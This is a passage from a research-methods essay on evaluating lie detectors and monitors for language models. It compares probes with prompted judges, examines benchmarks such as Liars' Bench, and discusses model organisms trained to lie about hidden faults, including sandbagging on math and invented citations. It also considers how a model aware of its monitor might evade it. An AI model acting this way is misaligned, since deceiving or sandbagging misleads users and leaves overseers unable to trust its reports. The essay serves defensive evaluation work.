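Access, data and compute can partly replace one another. Goyal and colleagues varied all three for the lie-detecting networks described above. They gave the networks text alone, then word probabilities, then internal states from one or more layers. The networks had 1,200 to 30,000 adjustable parameters and trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

On familiar lies, adding one internal layer helped more than adding 2,900 transcripts. The average AUROC was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and larger networks helped little.

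With all the data and full access, the networks' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the types of lies they had trained on and 0.67 on new types. When the networks had access to internal layers, training on more transcripts of the familiar types reduced the score on new types by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. More access also lowered the score when the new lies were wrong answers to users who had stated a harmful purpose, and on two of the models, detection of these lies ended up slightly worse than guessing. A 25-fold increase in network size raised the average by 0.030. Results on familiar lies would therefore have favored adding data and access that could make detection worse on new types.

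These figures probably overstate how much activations would help a good monitor, since a network that counts words extracts much less information from text than a language model does. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that the activations may partly reflect the system prompt that told the model to lie. Their contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test set, a form of oracle selection. The same experiment would be more informative on a realism ladder, with a prompted language model as the text-only baseline and the held-out step as the test.

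### Is a stronger judge a fair baseline?

Developers of cheap detectors sometimes object to comparisons with a large model that would be too expensive to run on every transcript. Kramár and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They tested detection of users' requests for help with cyberattacks, which is misuse rather than misalignment, but the costs are similar.

| Classifier | Weighted error on the test sets |
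|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| The probe selected for further experiments | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |

(The weighting penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most.)

The selected probe beats one prompted model and loses to two, though the error bars are wide. It also uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the prompted models need. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise found that simple probes matched medium-sized monitors with far less compute. It left open whether probes can detect anything that text monitors can't.

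A detector can be worth using because it is cheap to run, but the claim should then be about cost. The detector should be compared with systems that have the same budget, with the stronger judge's results included for reference. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the bad transcripts it reads but can read only 8% of all transcripts. If that 8% is chosen at random, the judge would catch about 7.6% of the bad transcripts. If a probe chooses the 8% instead, and its selection includes 80% of the bad transcripts, the two together would catch about 76%, assuming the judge still catches 95% of the bad ones it reads. Kramár and colleagues tested such a combination and found that passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were again wide.

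A more serious objection is that no stronger judge may exist when the subject model is the most capable one available. On the top step, the most relevant baseline may then be a copy of the subject model, which could share its blind spots. *Telling FIBS* includes false answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, on the assumption that monitors built on such models wouldn't flag them. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have served as a baseline there, because it supplied the labels and would have been scored against them.

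### May the judge read the reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often read it. A judge with access to this reasoning did best in Cooney and colleagues' study, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on models trained to lie, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. But the researchers had kept a lie only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, so every lie came with evidence in the text that the judge read. Cooney and colleagues say this partly explains the judge's score.

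The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on the subject model. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.95 or higher for most of the models that write out their reasoning. For four older models that don't, including Llama 3.3 70B, it was between 0.52 and 0.60. Other differences between the models may have contributed, but the judge was clearly unreliable when given only final answers.

There is a good argument for letting the judge read the agent's reasoning, since a baseline should use whatever the people running the defense will have. However, an outside auditor may not have the reasoning, and future models may reason less openly. Reasoning can also mislead judges, as it sometimes did in *No One Monitor Fits All* on tasks that tested for reward hacking. It can help or hurt probes. In *Telling FIBS*, keeping earlier reasoning in the context lowered the probes' AUROC on agent sessions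 by 0.13 to 0.17 for the smallest Nemotron model, but in a multiple-choice test it raised the AUROC for all the Nemotron models and for Kimi K3.

The simplest solution is to run both the new detector and the judge with and without the reasoning. A detector that doesn't use the reasoning should beat the judge that can't see it. If the detector loses to the judge that sees the reasoning, it may still be useful as a backup in case the reasoning becomes unreadable or misleading.

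### Baseline checklist

| Baseline | What it should share with the new defense | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Length, formatting or word counts | Training examples and labels | The data contain a shortcut and need repair |
| Simple probe | Activations, training examples and number of tries | The more complex probe is unnecessary |
| Same model, prompted | Underlying model and visible context | The special training or access adds little |
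| Stronger model, prompted | Visible context | The defense needs an advantage in cost or availability |
| Plain method with equal resources | Number of examples and amount of compute | The gain came from the resources |
| Text monitor without the new detector, against the two combined | False positive rate | The new detector finds nothing extra |

For every row, the builder should record:

- how many prompts or settings the developer tried, and on which data;
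- whether the method saw the system prompt, the reasoning, the output probabilities or the activations;
- which data set the threshold, and the false positive rate that resulted on the held-out step;
- recall at two or more false positive rates, such as 1% and 5%;
- the share of good and bad transcripts that the method refused to judge;
- the cost per 1,000 transcripts, with training costs listed separately;
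- which model or person supplied the labels, so that no baseline is scored against its own verdicts.

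## Reading results across the steps

Once the detectors and baselines have run on every step, the builder can check whether methods that win on step 1 also tend to win on step 5. If they do, developers can do most of their work on transcripts that are easy to produce and save the ones that are hard to produce for a final check. Image classification researchers have studied this question with thousands of models, and they disagree about the answer.

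### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on data like its training set and on data from a different source. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other. They scaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

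The points often fell almost exactly on a rising straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and 98.4% among 162 models on the WILDS satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbors fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line without taking it off the line.

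Where this pattern holds, every model is less accurate on the new data, but the models that did best on the old data usually still do best. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that absolute scores on ImageNet predict results on other image benchmarks poorly, and that rankings predict them better.

Rankings can also carry over to real cases with language models. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict what happens when a company changes something. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between results on the benchmark and on real changes was 0.92, where 1 means the same order. In 89% of pairs, the model that did better on the benchmark also did better on real changes. Claude Sonnet dropped from second place on the benchmark to fifth on real changes, but the models in fourth to eighth place there had nearly equal scores.

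### Effective robustness

If all models lie on one line, a good out-of-distribution score may only reflect a good in-distribution score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models. Model A scores 80% on familiar photos and 75% on new ones. Model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly better on the new photos, but it lost 14 points and Model A lost only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define

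effective robustness = S_out − β(S_in),

where S_in and S_out are a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, and β(S_in) is the out-of-distribution score of an ordinary model with the same S_in. They estimated β from 78 standard ImageNet models, leaving out every model with a special robustness method.

Here is an invented case for lie detectors. A builder trains a few dozen ordinary probes with different layers, seeds and amounts of data, and finds that their AUROCs on steps 1 and 4 follow the line

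Φ⁻¹(step 4) = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(step 1).

For a probe that scores 0.90 on step 1, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Half of that is 0.64, which converts back to a predicted AUROC of 0.74 on step 4.

| Detector | Step 1 | Step 4 | Predicted for step 4 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Same probe, trained on more varied prompts | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Larger probe | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

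Of these detectors, the larger probe is the best one to deploy because it has the best score on step 4. But the varied prompts had an effect that ordinary improvements don't have, so the obvious next experiment is to train the larger probe on them.

A method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both data sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the out-of-distribution score with the method minus the score without it. In the invented example, this is 0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02. In their tests on video frames, models trained to resist small hostile changes to images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

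Most of the tested robustness methods did little on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, which sometimes helped slightly. Robustness to artificial corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on re-collected ImageNet photos (correlation 0.24), and robustness to adversarial changes didn't predict it at all (−0.05). A detector that is unusually robust on the constructed steps of a ladder may therefore have no such advantage on the natural ones.

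ImageNet-A consists of photos that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. If a realism step is made from one detector's failures, the line relating scores on that step to scores on the previous one would probably bend in the same way, and a builder should allow for this when drawing it.

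Prompted monitors may follow a different line from the probes because they haven't trained on step 1. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training fell off the usual line, with scores on the two test sets closer to equal. The builder should fit β separately for trained and prompted detectors. Otherwise, a prompted monitor may appear robust merely because it never specialized in step 1.

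### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On the tumor slides from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes five patterns in how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new data. Four come from an earlier study, which had found no cases where one fell as the other rose.

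| Pattern across models | Example | What a lead on the familiar data suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | ImageNet to re-collected ImageNet photos | A lead on the new data |
| Vertical line | PACS, from sketches to photos | Little, since models that tie on familiar data differ widely on new data |
| No clear trend | Wildlife photos from one camera to another | Little |
| Falling line | Tumor slides from a new hospital | A worse result on the new data |
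| Flat line at low accuracy | DomainNet, from infographics to quick drawings | Nothing, since no model works |

Teney and colleagues looked for cases where accuracy at a new hospital falls as accuracy at familiar hospitals rises. They took ten networks pretrained on the tumor slides with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes over the data. They also trained thousands of classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose along with accuracy at the familiar ones, then fell as the classifiers kept improving on familiar slides.

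Leaving out some of the models can hide this pattern in the same data. When the researchers plotted only the classifiers with ten passes of ordinary training, with all ten networks together, they saw a vertical line. Many studies similarly keep only the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score, as pooled validation does, and so discard the models that could have revealed a trade-off.

Falling lines also appeared in four of five further data sets, including one where models classify abstracts of scientific papers from a later period. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common such cases are, but their result shows that a builder shouldn't assume the line rises without checking. On the coding ladder, the builder can check without using the held-out steps, by training probes on step 1 and scoring every saved checkpoint on steps 2 and 3.

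### Tests that never move the misleading cue

Scores can fall across the steps when a cue that helps on familiar data misleads on new data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, the images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube scores well on these images but can miss the condition in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

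*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks never test for this. If tubes are just as informative in the test images, a classifier that relies on them will look robust. The paper calls such a benchmark misspecified. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable only if the misleading cue's correlation with the label reverses in the new data or its signal-to-noise ratio is sufficiently lower there.

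Two invented detectors illustrate what "sufficiently" means. One flags every report in which a coding agent writes "all tests pass". The other compares the report with the log and has a balanced accuracy of 80% at every step.

| False reports with the phrase | Honest reports with the phrase | Balanced accuracy, phrase detector | Balanced accuracy, log reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
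| 85% | 15% | 85% | 80% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 80% |

If the first row is step 1 and the second is step 4, the cue has become weaker but the phrase detector still performs best. Only a test like the one in the third or fourth row reveals its weakness.

On a test that meets the condition, models that rely on the cue gain in-distribution accuracy and lose out-of-distribution accuracy, so plotting one against the other across models should not produce a strong upward line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore treat such a line, called "accuracy on the line", as a sign that the test is misspecified. The absence of a line is weaker evidence that a test is good, because noisy labels or a small test set can also hide the correlation.

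Colored MNIST meets the condition by design, and so does Waterbirds, an artificial data set that reverses each type of bird's usual background in the test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and describes shifts like those in DomainBed as subtler. The tumor slides may also meet the condition, since they show no clear line. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers found misleading cues to be a concern in CivilComments too. The satellite images do not meet the condition, because their line is nearly perfect.

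Unfamiliar data alone don't meet the condition. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test contains new kinds of input, from correlation shift, where the relation between a cue and the label changes. Moving from Python projects to Rust projects is a diversity shift, and the phrase detector could pass it easily. Adding honest reports that contain the phrase is a correlation shift. A benchmark builder can also increase a correlation shift in steps. *SpurAudio* (2026) did this for sound classification by making misleading background sounds more frequent, and accuracy fell at each level.

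A benchmark can also stop meeting the condition when the training data change. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), worst-case accuracy on Colored MNIST came much closer to typical accuracy once the training data included a second domain with reversed colors. Likewise, once developers have trained a model on honest reports that contain the phrase, the benchmark's builder needs a different cue to test.

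Ordinary benchmarks are still useful because natural test sets measure how models perform on shifts that actually occur. If a cue stays informative wherever people use the detector, relying on it does little harm on average. A builder who keeps only tests without a rising line will also exaggerate how often shortcuts fail. It makes sense to use the natural steps to estimate ordinary performance and to add a variant of at least one step in which a suspected cue is absent or reversed. The cues most worth testing are those the subject model could easily change, such as its wording, because a model that is hiding something would have a reason to change them.

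### Failures inside an average

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on a whole test set but worse on most of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for subsets of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and checked these subsets on models they had not used in the search.

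| Test set | All examples | Largest subset found with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor slides from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photos from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

(A falling line here means a correlation of −0.3 or lower.)

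For the X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. The correlation can change sign like this when models differ much more on the examples outside the subset. Suppose detector A gets 60% of 800 transcripts right and 95% of another 200, while detector B gets 64% of the 800 right and 60% of the 200. Detector A is more accurate overall, by 67% to 63%, although it does worse on four fifths of the transcripts.

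The correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the selected subsets weren't simply the hardest examples. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. The pattern in the selected subsets also held, though more weakly, when the search and the check used different families of networks.

However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for subsets with falling lines, and they checked those subsets on new models rather than new examples. It is often unclear what the examples in a subset have in common. The X-ray subset had a larger share of patients in one category of pleural conditions (68% against 61%), but automatic descriptions of the photo subsets were inconsistent. Vision-language models that the researchers hadn't trained on these data showed rising lines even on the subsets. So the study is good evidence that an average can hide a reversal,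 but weaker evidence about how often this harms a group that users would recognize.

Few builders can train thousands of detectors, but they can split the results by type of fault instead. The types should be defined before the test, because a search through enough subgroups will almost always find a reversal by chance. Results may well differ by type. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores of probes built for different kinds of deception and found that some pairs were positively correlated, some negatively, and some hardly at all.

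### What to report

The main result should be a curve for each method, showing its score on every step with error bars. In numbers, the curves for five detectors might look like this (all the AUROCs are invented):

| Detector | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
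| Strong model, prompted | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Subject model, prompted | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Word counts | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

An average can hide a poor result on one step, so the worst step's score should be reported with it. The nonlinear probe and the prompted subject model have similar averages (0.81 and 0.83), but the probe's worst score is 0.58 and the subject model's is 0.76. For alignment training, the worst step is the one with the highest remaining rate of misbehavior.

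Each step also needs a breakdown by type of fault. Suppose the bad transcripts on step 4 are divided equally among three types:

| Detector | False test results | Exaggerated success | Hidden edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, prompted | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Linear probe | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The strong model leads overall, but the probe is better at finding hidden edits. If hidden edits made up 70% of real cases and the other two types 15% each, the probe would lead 0.79 to 0.75. With only 17 bad transcripts per type, each of these scores would have a standard error of about 0.07, so a builder who cares about the breakdown by type needs a step with more transcripts.

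Finally, the report should show how well the rankings on different steps agree. The Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the change in each method's rank. On step 1 the five detectors rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the order listed, and on step 5 they rank 5, 3, 1, 2, 4. The changes are 4, 1, −2, −2 and −1, and their squares add up to 26. So ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

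The correlations from each step to the next are 1.0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. But small changes in the detectors' order accumulate across steps, so good agreement between neighboring steps doesn't justify using step 1 to choose a detector for step 5.

Comparing only five methods gives very little evidence about rank agreement in general. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, 68% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For an observed correlation of −0.3, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.79. Adding methods narrows the interval slowly. In a study of AI agents with 13 entries, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) found an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45 and treated the result as only suggestive. With 20 methods, an observed correlation of 0.7 would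 have an interval from about 0.37 to 0.87. Twenty versions of the same probe would not count as 20 methods, because they are likely to fail together.

A direct comparison between two detectors can be much more convincing. With 50 bad and 50 good transcripts on step 5, the 0.24 difference between the strong prompted model and the nonlinear probe is more than three standard errors. The builder can be fairly confident that this model overtook this probe, but still doesn't know whether probes usually lose their lead.

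*SHELF* (2026) shows how to report rank agreement when there are more entries to rank. It ranks 24 text-embedding models on an artificial library catalog and on two real collections. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling the models, to test whether the order would hold for a different selection. Before running three of their four task types, they fixed a rule for claiming agreement. It required a correlation of at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, on at least three of the four task types against both real collections.

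Results on two high steps can also agree merely because some detectors are better everywhere. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) deals with this by removing the effect of in-distribution performance before correlating the results on two out-of-distribution test sets. A builder with enough detectors can similarly check whether those with high effective robustness on step 4 also have it on step 5. If they don't, high effective robustness on step 4 is weak evidence about step 5.

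### Beyond the last step

Predicting results for a capable model that hides its aims still means extrapolating past the top step. A detector that scores 0.88, 0.87, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.87 on the five steps might not score about 0.87 on such a model.

This flat curve suggests that the detector doesn't depend much on what changed between steps, such as the origin of the fault or the task format. It should do about as well on new cases that fall between the tested ones. It is also a better candidate for further work than a detector whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.58. But even these conclusions need enough data, because with 50 bad and 50 good transcripts per step, a real fall of about 0.09 from the first step to the last could still look flat.

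But a flat curve has several possible explanations. The detector may respond to the fault itself, or to a cue that every step shares. In the phrase example, the phrase detector's curve would be flat if 90% of false reports and 10% of honest ones contained the phrase at every step. The curve could also be flat because the higher steps aren't more realistic. The realism measurements can help rule that out, and a variant with the shared cue removed can test whether the detector relies on it.

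More data from the existing steps may not settle which explanation is right. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of shifts that look the same in the data a method can observe. A predictor should keep using a certain variable under one shift but drop it under a large version of the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general "no free lunch" point that no method can handle arbitrary shifts, so theory can only state, test and use assumptions about the shift.

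Automatic forecasts of performance have the same weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict how well models will do on new data. The algorithms failed on data sets whose subgroups carried strong misleading cues. On the object categories of PACS, which lack such cues, the average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79.

Extrapolating to more capable subject models is also risky, because a trend can reverse as models get larger. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared language models' accuracy with how consistently they answered reworded questions. The correlation was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among larger ones.

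Deliberate evasion is an even harder case. Miller and colleagues derived their straight line in a simple mathematical model where the direction of the shift is random and independent of the classifiers. They note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift. A subject model that knows about its monitor could be such an adversary.

A forecast for an untestable case should include the assumption it depends on. For example, researchers might write, "We expect an AUROC of about 0.87 on a model that hides its aims, provided that its false reports still contradict its logs." Other researchers can then challenge that assumption by training a model organism to tamper with its logs and running the detector on it. This test would belong with the worst-case organisms, outside the ladder, and an AUROC near 0.5 would refute the forecast for any model that can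 tamper with its logs.

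## Lie detectors and alignment training followed across the steps

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 each test one defense at two or three levels of realism. None covers every level, but readers can treat each as a small graded benchmark and ask what changed from one level to the next.

### Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. Its seven data sets differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about. Some lies result from a prompt and some from fine-tuning. Others occur when a user states a harmful purpose and the model gives a wrong answer, perhaps to avoid helping.

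According to Cooney and colleagues, probes and classifiers based on output probabilities had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of these settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* shows how widely a single detector's results can vary. The paper trained a simple probe for Mistral Small 24B on lies from other sources and ran it on four of the data sets. It also estimated a ceiling for each set by training a probe on half of it and testing on the other half.

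| Data set | Why the model lies | What it lies about | AUROC, simple probe | AUROC, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A prompt tells it to convince the user | Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Researchers trained it to keep a secret | The user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | The user has a harmful purpose | Biology or computer security | 0.31 | 0.82 |
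| Harm pressure, knowledge report | The user has a harmful purpose | Whether it knows the answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Lies that a prompt openly asks for are easy to detect. Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game. But on the knowledge reports, the simple probe scores most lies as less deceptive than most honest answers. The original benchmark found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.12 on those reports. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that models represent false denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from plain fabrications.

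The labels allow a simpler explanation. Under the labeling rule Goyal and colleagues describe, every lie in this data set is a denial of knowledge, while an honest answer can be either an admission or a true denial. A probe that scores confident claims higher than denials would rank most pairs the wrong way round, even if it had learned nothing about lying. A probe trained on this data set could also get a near-perfect score by recognizing denials.

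The multiple-choice labels have a different problem, which is that the answer key may be wrong. The questions come from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, and a checking model used by Cooney and colleagues disputed the key on about 30% of them. Among Llama's answers in Liars' Bench, it disputed the key for 13% of those labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. A lie label can still be right when the key is wrong, because a model that abandons a mistaken belief under pressure is still lying. But in the worst case, where every disputed label is wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (66% + 87%) / 2 = 76.5%.

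The lies in Liars' Bench form a rough progression by origin, from prompted lies to trained ones to lies that nobody asked for. But the topic and the form of the question also change, so a fall in the score could come from any of the three. It would help most to test the same lie with two different origins, as Cooney and colleagues did for one of their faults.

### Thirty-one models prompted to lie

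*Did you lie?*, the study by Cooney and colleagues, compares four detectors:

| Detector | What it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The conversation and the model's written reasoning, without the system prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | A classifier trained on factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive |
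| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" | A classifier trained on honest and false answers about which country a city is in |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated follow-up questions | A classifier trained on answers to science questions |

The Apollo probe's published threshold turned out to be wrong. Here the researchers set the thresholds of all three trained detectors to flag 1% of ordinary answers. They trained each detector separately for every subject model, including every model organism, so a poor score can't be due to a probe built for a different model.

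The lowest step, called Varied Deception, uses trivia questions that the subject model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model gets each question twice, once with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that induce lying. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stand by its lie when challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that ask a follow-up question.

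The 31 open models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Encouragingly, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between detector performance and a general capability index.

The trend has many exceptions, though. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.73 on the more capable Kimi K2.6. The judge's trend probably arises partly because it does worse on models that don't write out their reasoning. It scored 0.87 on Qwen3-8B but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, although the two models have almost the same capability score (13 and 14).

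### Checking what a trained liar believes

For the higher step, the researchers trained each of seven faults into each of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Four faults came from AuditBench: inventing citations about AI safety, avoiding answers that could increase animal suffering, praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, and promoting itself over other models. The fifth made the model believe that the user was female, and the sixth that the user was male. The seventh made it underperform on math questions in English. One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently, which left 13 model organisms.

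Each organism began as a system prompt. The base model answered about 2,000 questions while following the prompt, and another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers with the prompt removed. The trained model reasons openly about its hidden behavior but denies it in its answer to the user.

To rule out trained reflexes, the researchers kept only the denials whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They had trained that reasoning too, so it might not reflect what the model was computing. They therefore also tested some of the beliefs on new kinds of task, including the translation test for the gender models. The math models got disguised problems, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. On 94% of these new problems, the models reasoned about underperforming.

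Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that some method has already detected. Here that method was reading the model's reasoning, which the judge also does. In an extreme case, the judge catches every lie the model admits in its reasoning and no others. If the model lies 100 times and admits 60 of those lies, the filter keeps only the 60, and the judge's recall is 100% on the test set but 60% on all the lies.

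This bias affects the comparison between the judge and the probes more than the comparison among the probes, but it may also raise the probes' scores. Cooney and colleagues point out that lies one method can detect might also be easier for other methods to detect, and nobody yet knows how strong this effect is.

### Separating the training from the behavior

On the trained models, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions. The judge reached 0.82.

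These figures alone don't show that training makes lies harder to detect, because the lies are also about different things. In a control experiment that helps separate the effects of training and topic, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the same system prompts they had used to create the gender organisms, so that it denied knowing the user's gender because it was instructed to.

| Detector | Trivia lies, prompted | Gender denials, prompted | All trained organisms, median |
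|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.82 |

(Balanced accuracy. The first two columns are for Qwen 3.5 27B.)

The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions had already failed on the prompted denials, before any fine-tuning, so their low scores on the organisms are poor evidence about trained lying. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted denials, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of its lower score on the organisms. Someone who saw only the first and last columns would have blamed training for all three low scores.

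A difference between the test sets may explain why two of the detectors failed so early. In the trivia test, lies and honest answers come with different system prompts, so a detector can succeed by recognizing a prompt that calls for dishonesty. The gender test uses the same system prompt for every question. To check this explanation, the researchers could run the trivia test with a single prompt, such as one that tells the model to lie about geography and be honest about everything else. If the Apollo probe's score then dropped to about 0.50, the probe had probably been detecting the prompt.

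The falls in median score also depend somewhat on which subject models are included. The Did-You-Lie probe's median fell by only 0.16, but on the two Qwen models that became organisms, it had scored 0.93 and 0.88 on trivia, so its fall there was closer to 0.26. The unrelated questions, which had scored 0.76 and 0.80 on those models, fell by only slightly more. The Did-You-Lie probe is still the best of the three on the organisms, but it is less clear that it keeps its performance better than the others.

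The study has two main gaps as a graded benchmark. First, its four detectors don't include a judge that reads only the final answers. Such a judge should score near 0.50 on the organisms, because their denials look the same whether or not they are true. A higher score would mean the text contains clues to which denials are false. Second, the study doesn't vary capability together with whether a lie is prompted or trained. The 31 models were all prompted to lie, and the trained liars all have 27 billion parameters. Training the gender fault into the Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion and 122 billion parameters, which are already in the prompted test, would show whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models improve.

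### How good a lie detector has to be

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit that also uses other tools. The strong hope is that it can support a confident claim about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model thinks it has a certain goal.

Suppose an auditor considers it equally likely that a model has a hidden goal and that it doesn't. The model denies having one, and the detector raises no alarm. If the detector catches 91% of lies and wrongly flags 9% of honest answers, the chance that the model is lying falls from 50% to 9%. Those rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.91, the best result for any single-layer detector on GLM-5.1, which was measured on prompted lies. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, with equal error rates on lies and honest answers, the chance would still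 be 35%. So the strong hope is far from realistic for these detectors, though the weak hope remains plausible.

The choice of base model also limits what a detector can achieve. Most earlier organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama about four AuditBench faults that nobody had trained into it, it confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A detector that relies on a model's knowledge of itself can't work well if the model has little. Builders should therefore ask the base model their audit questions before planting a fault in it.

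### A second test of the same organisms

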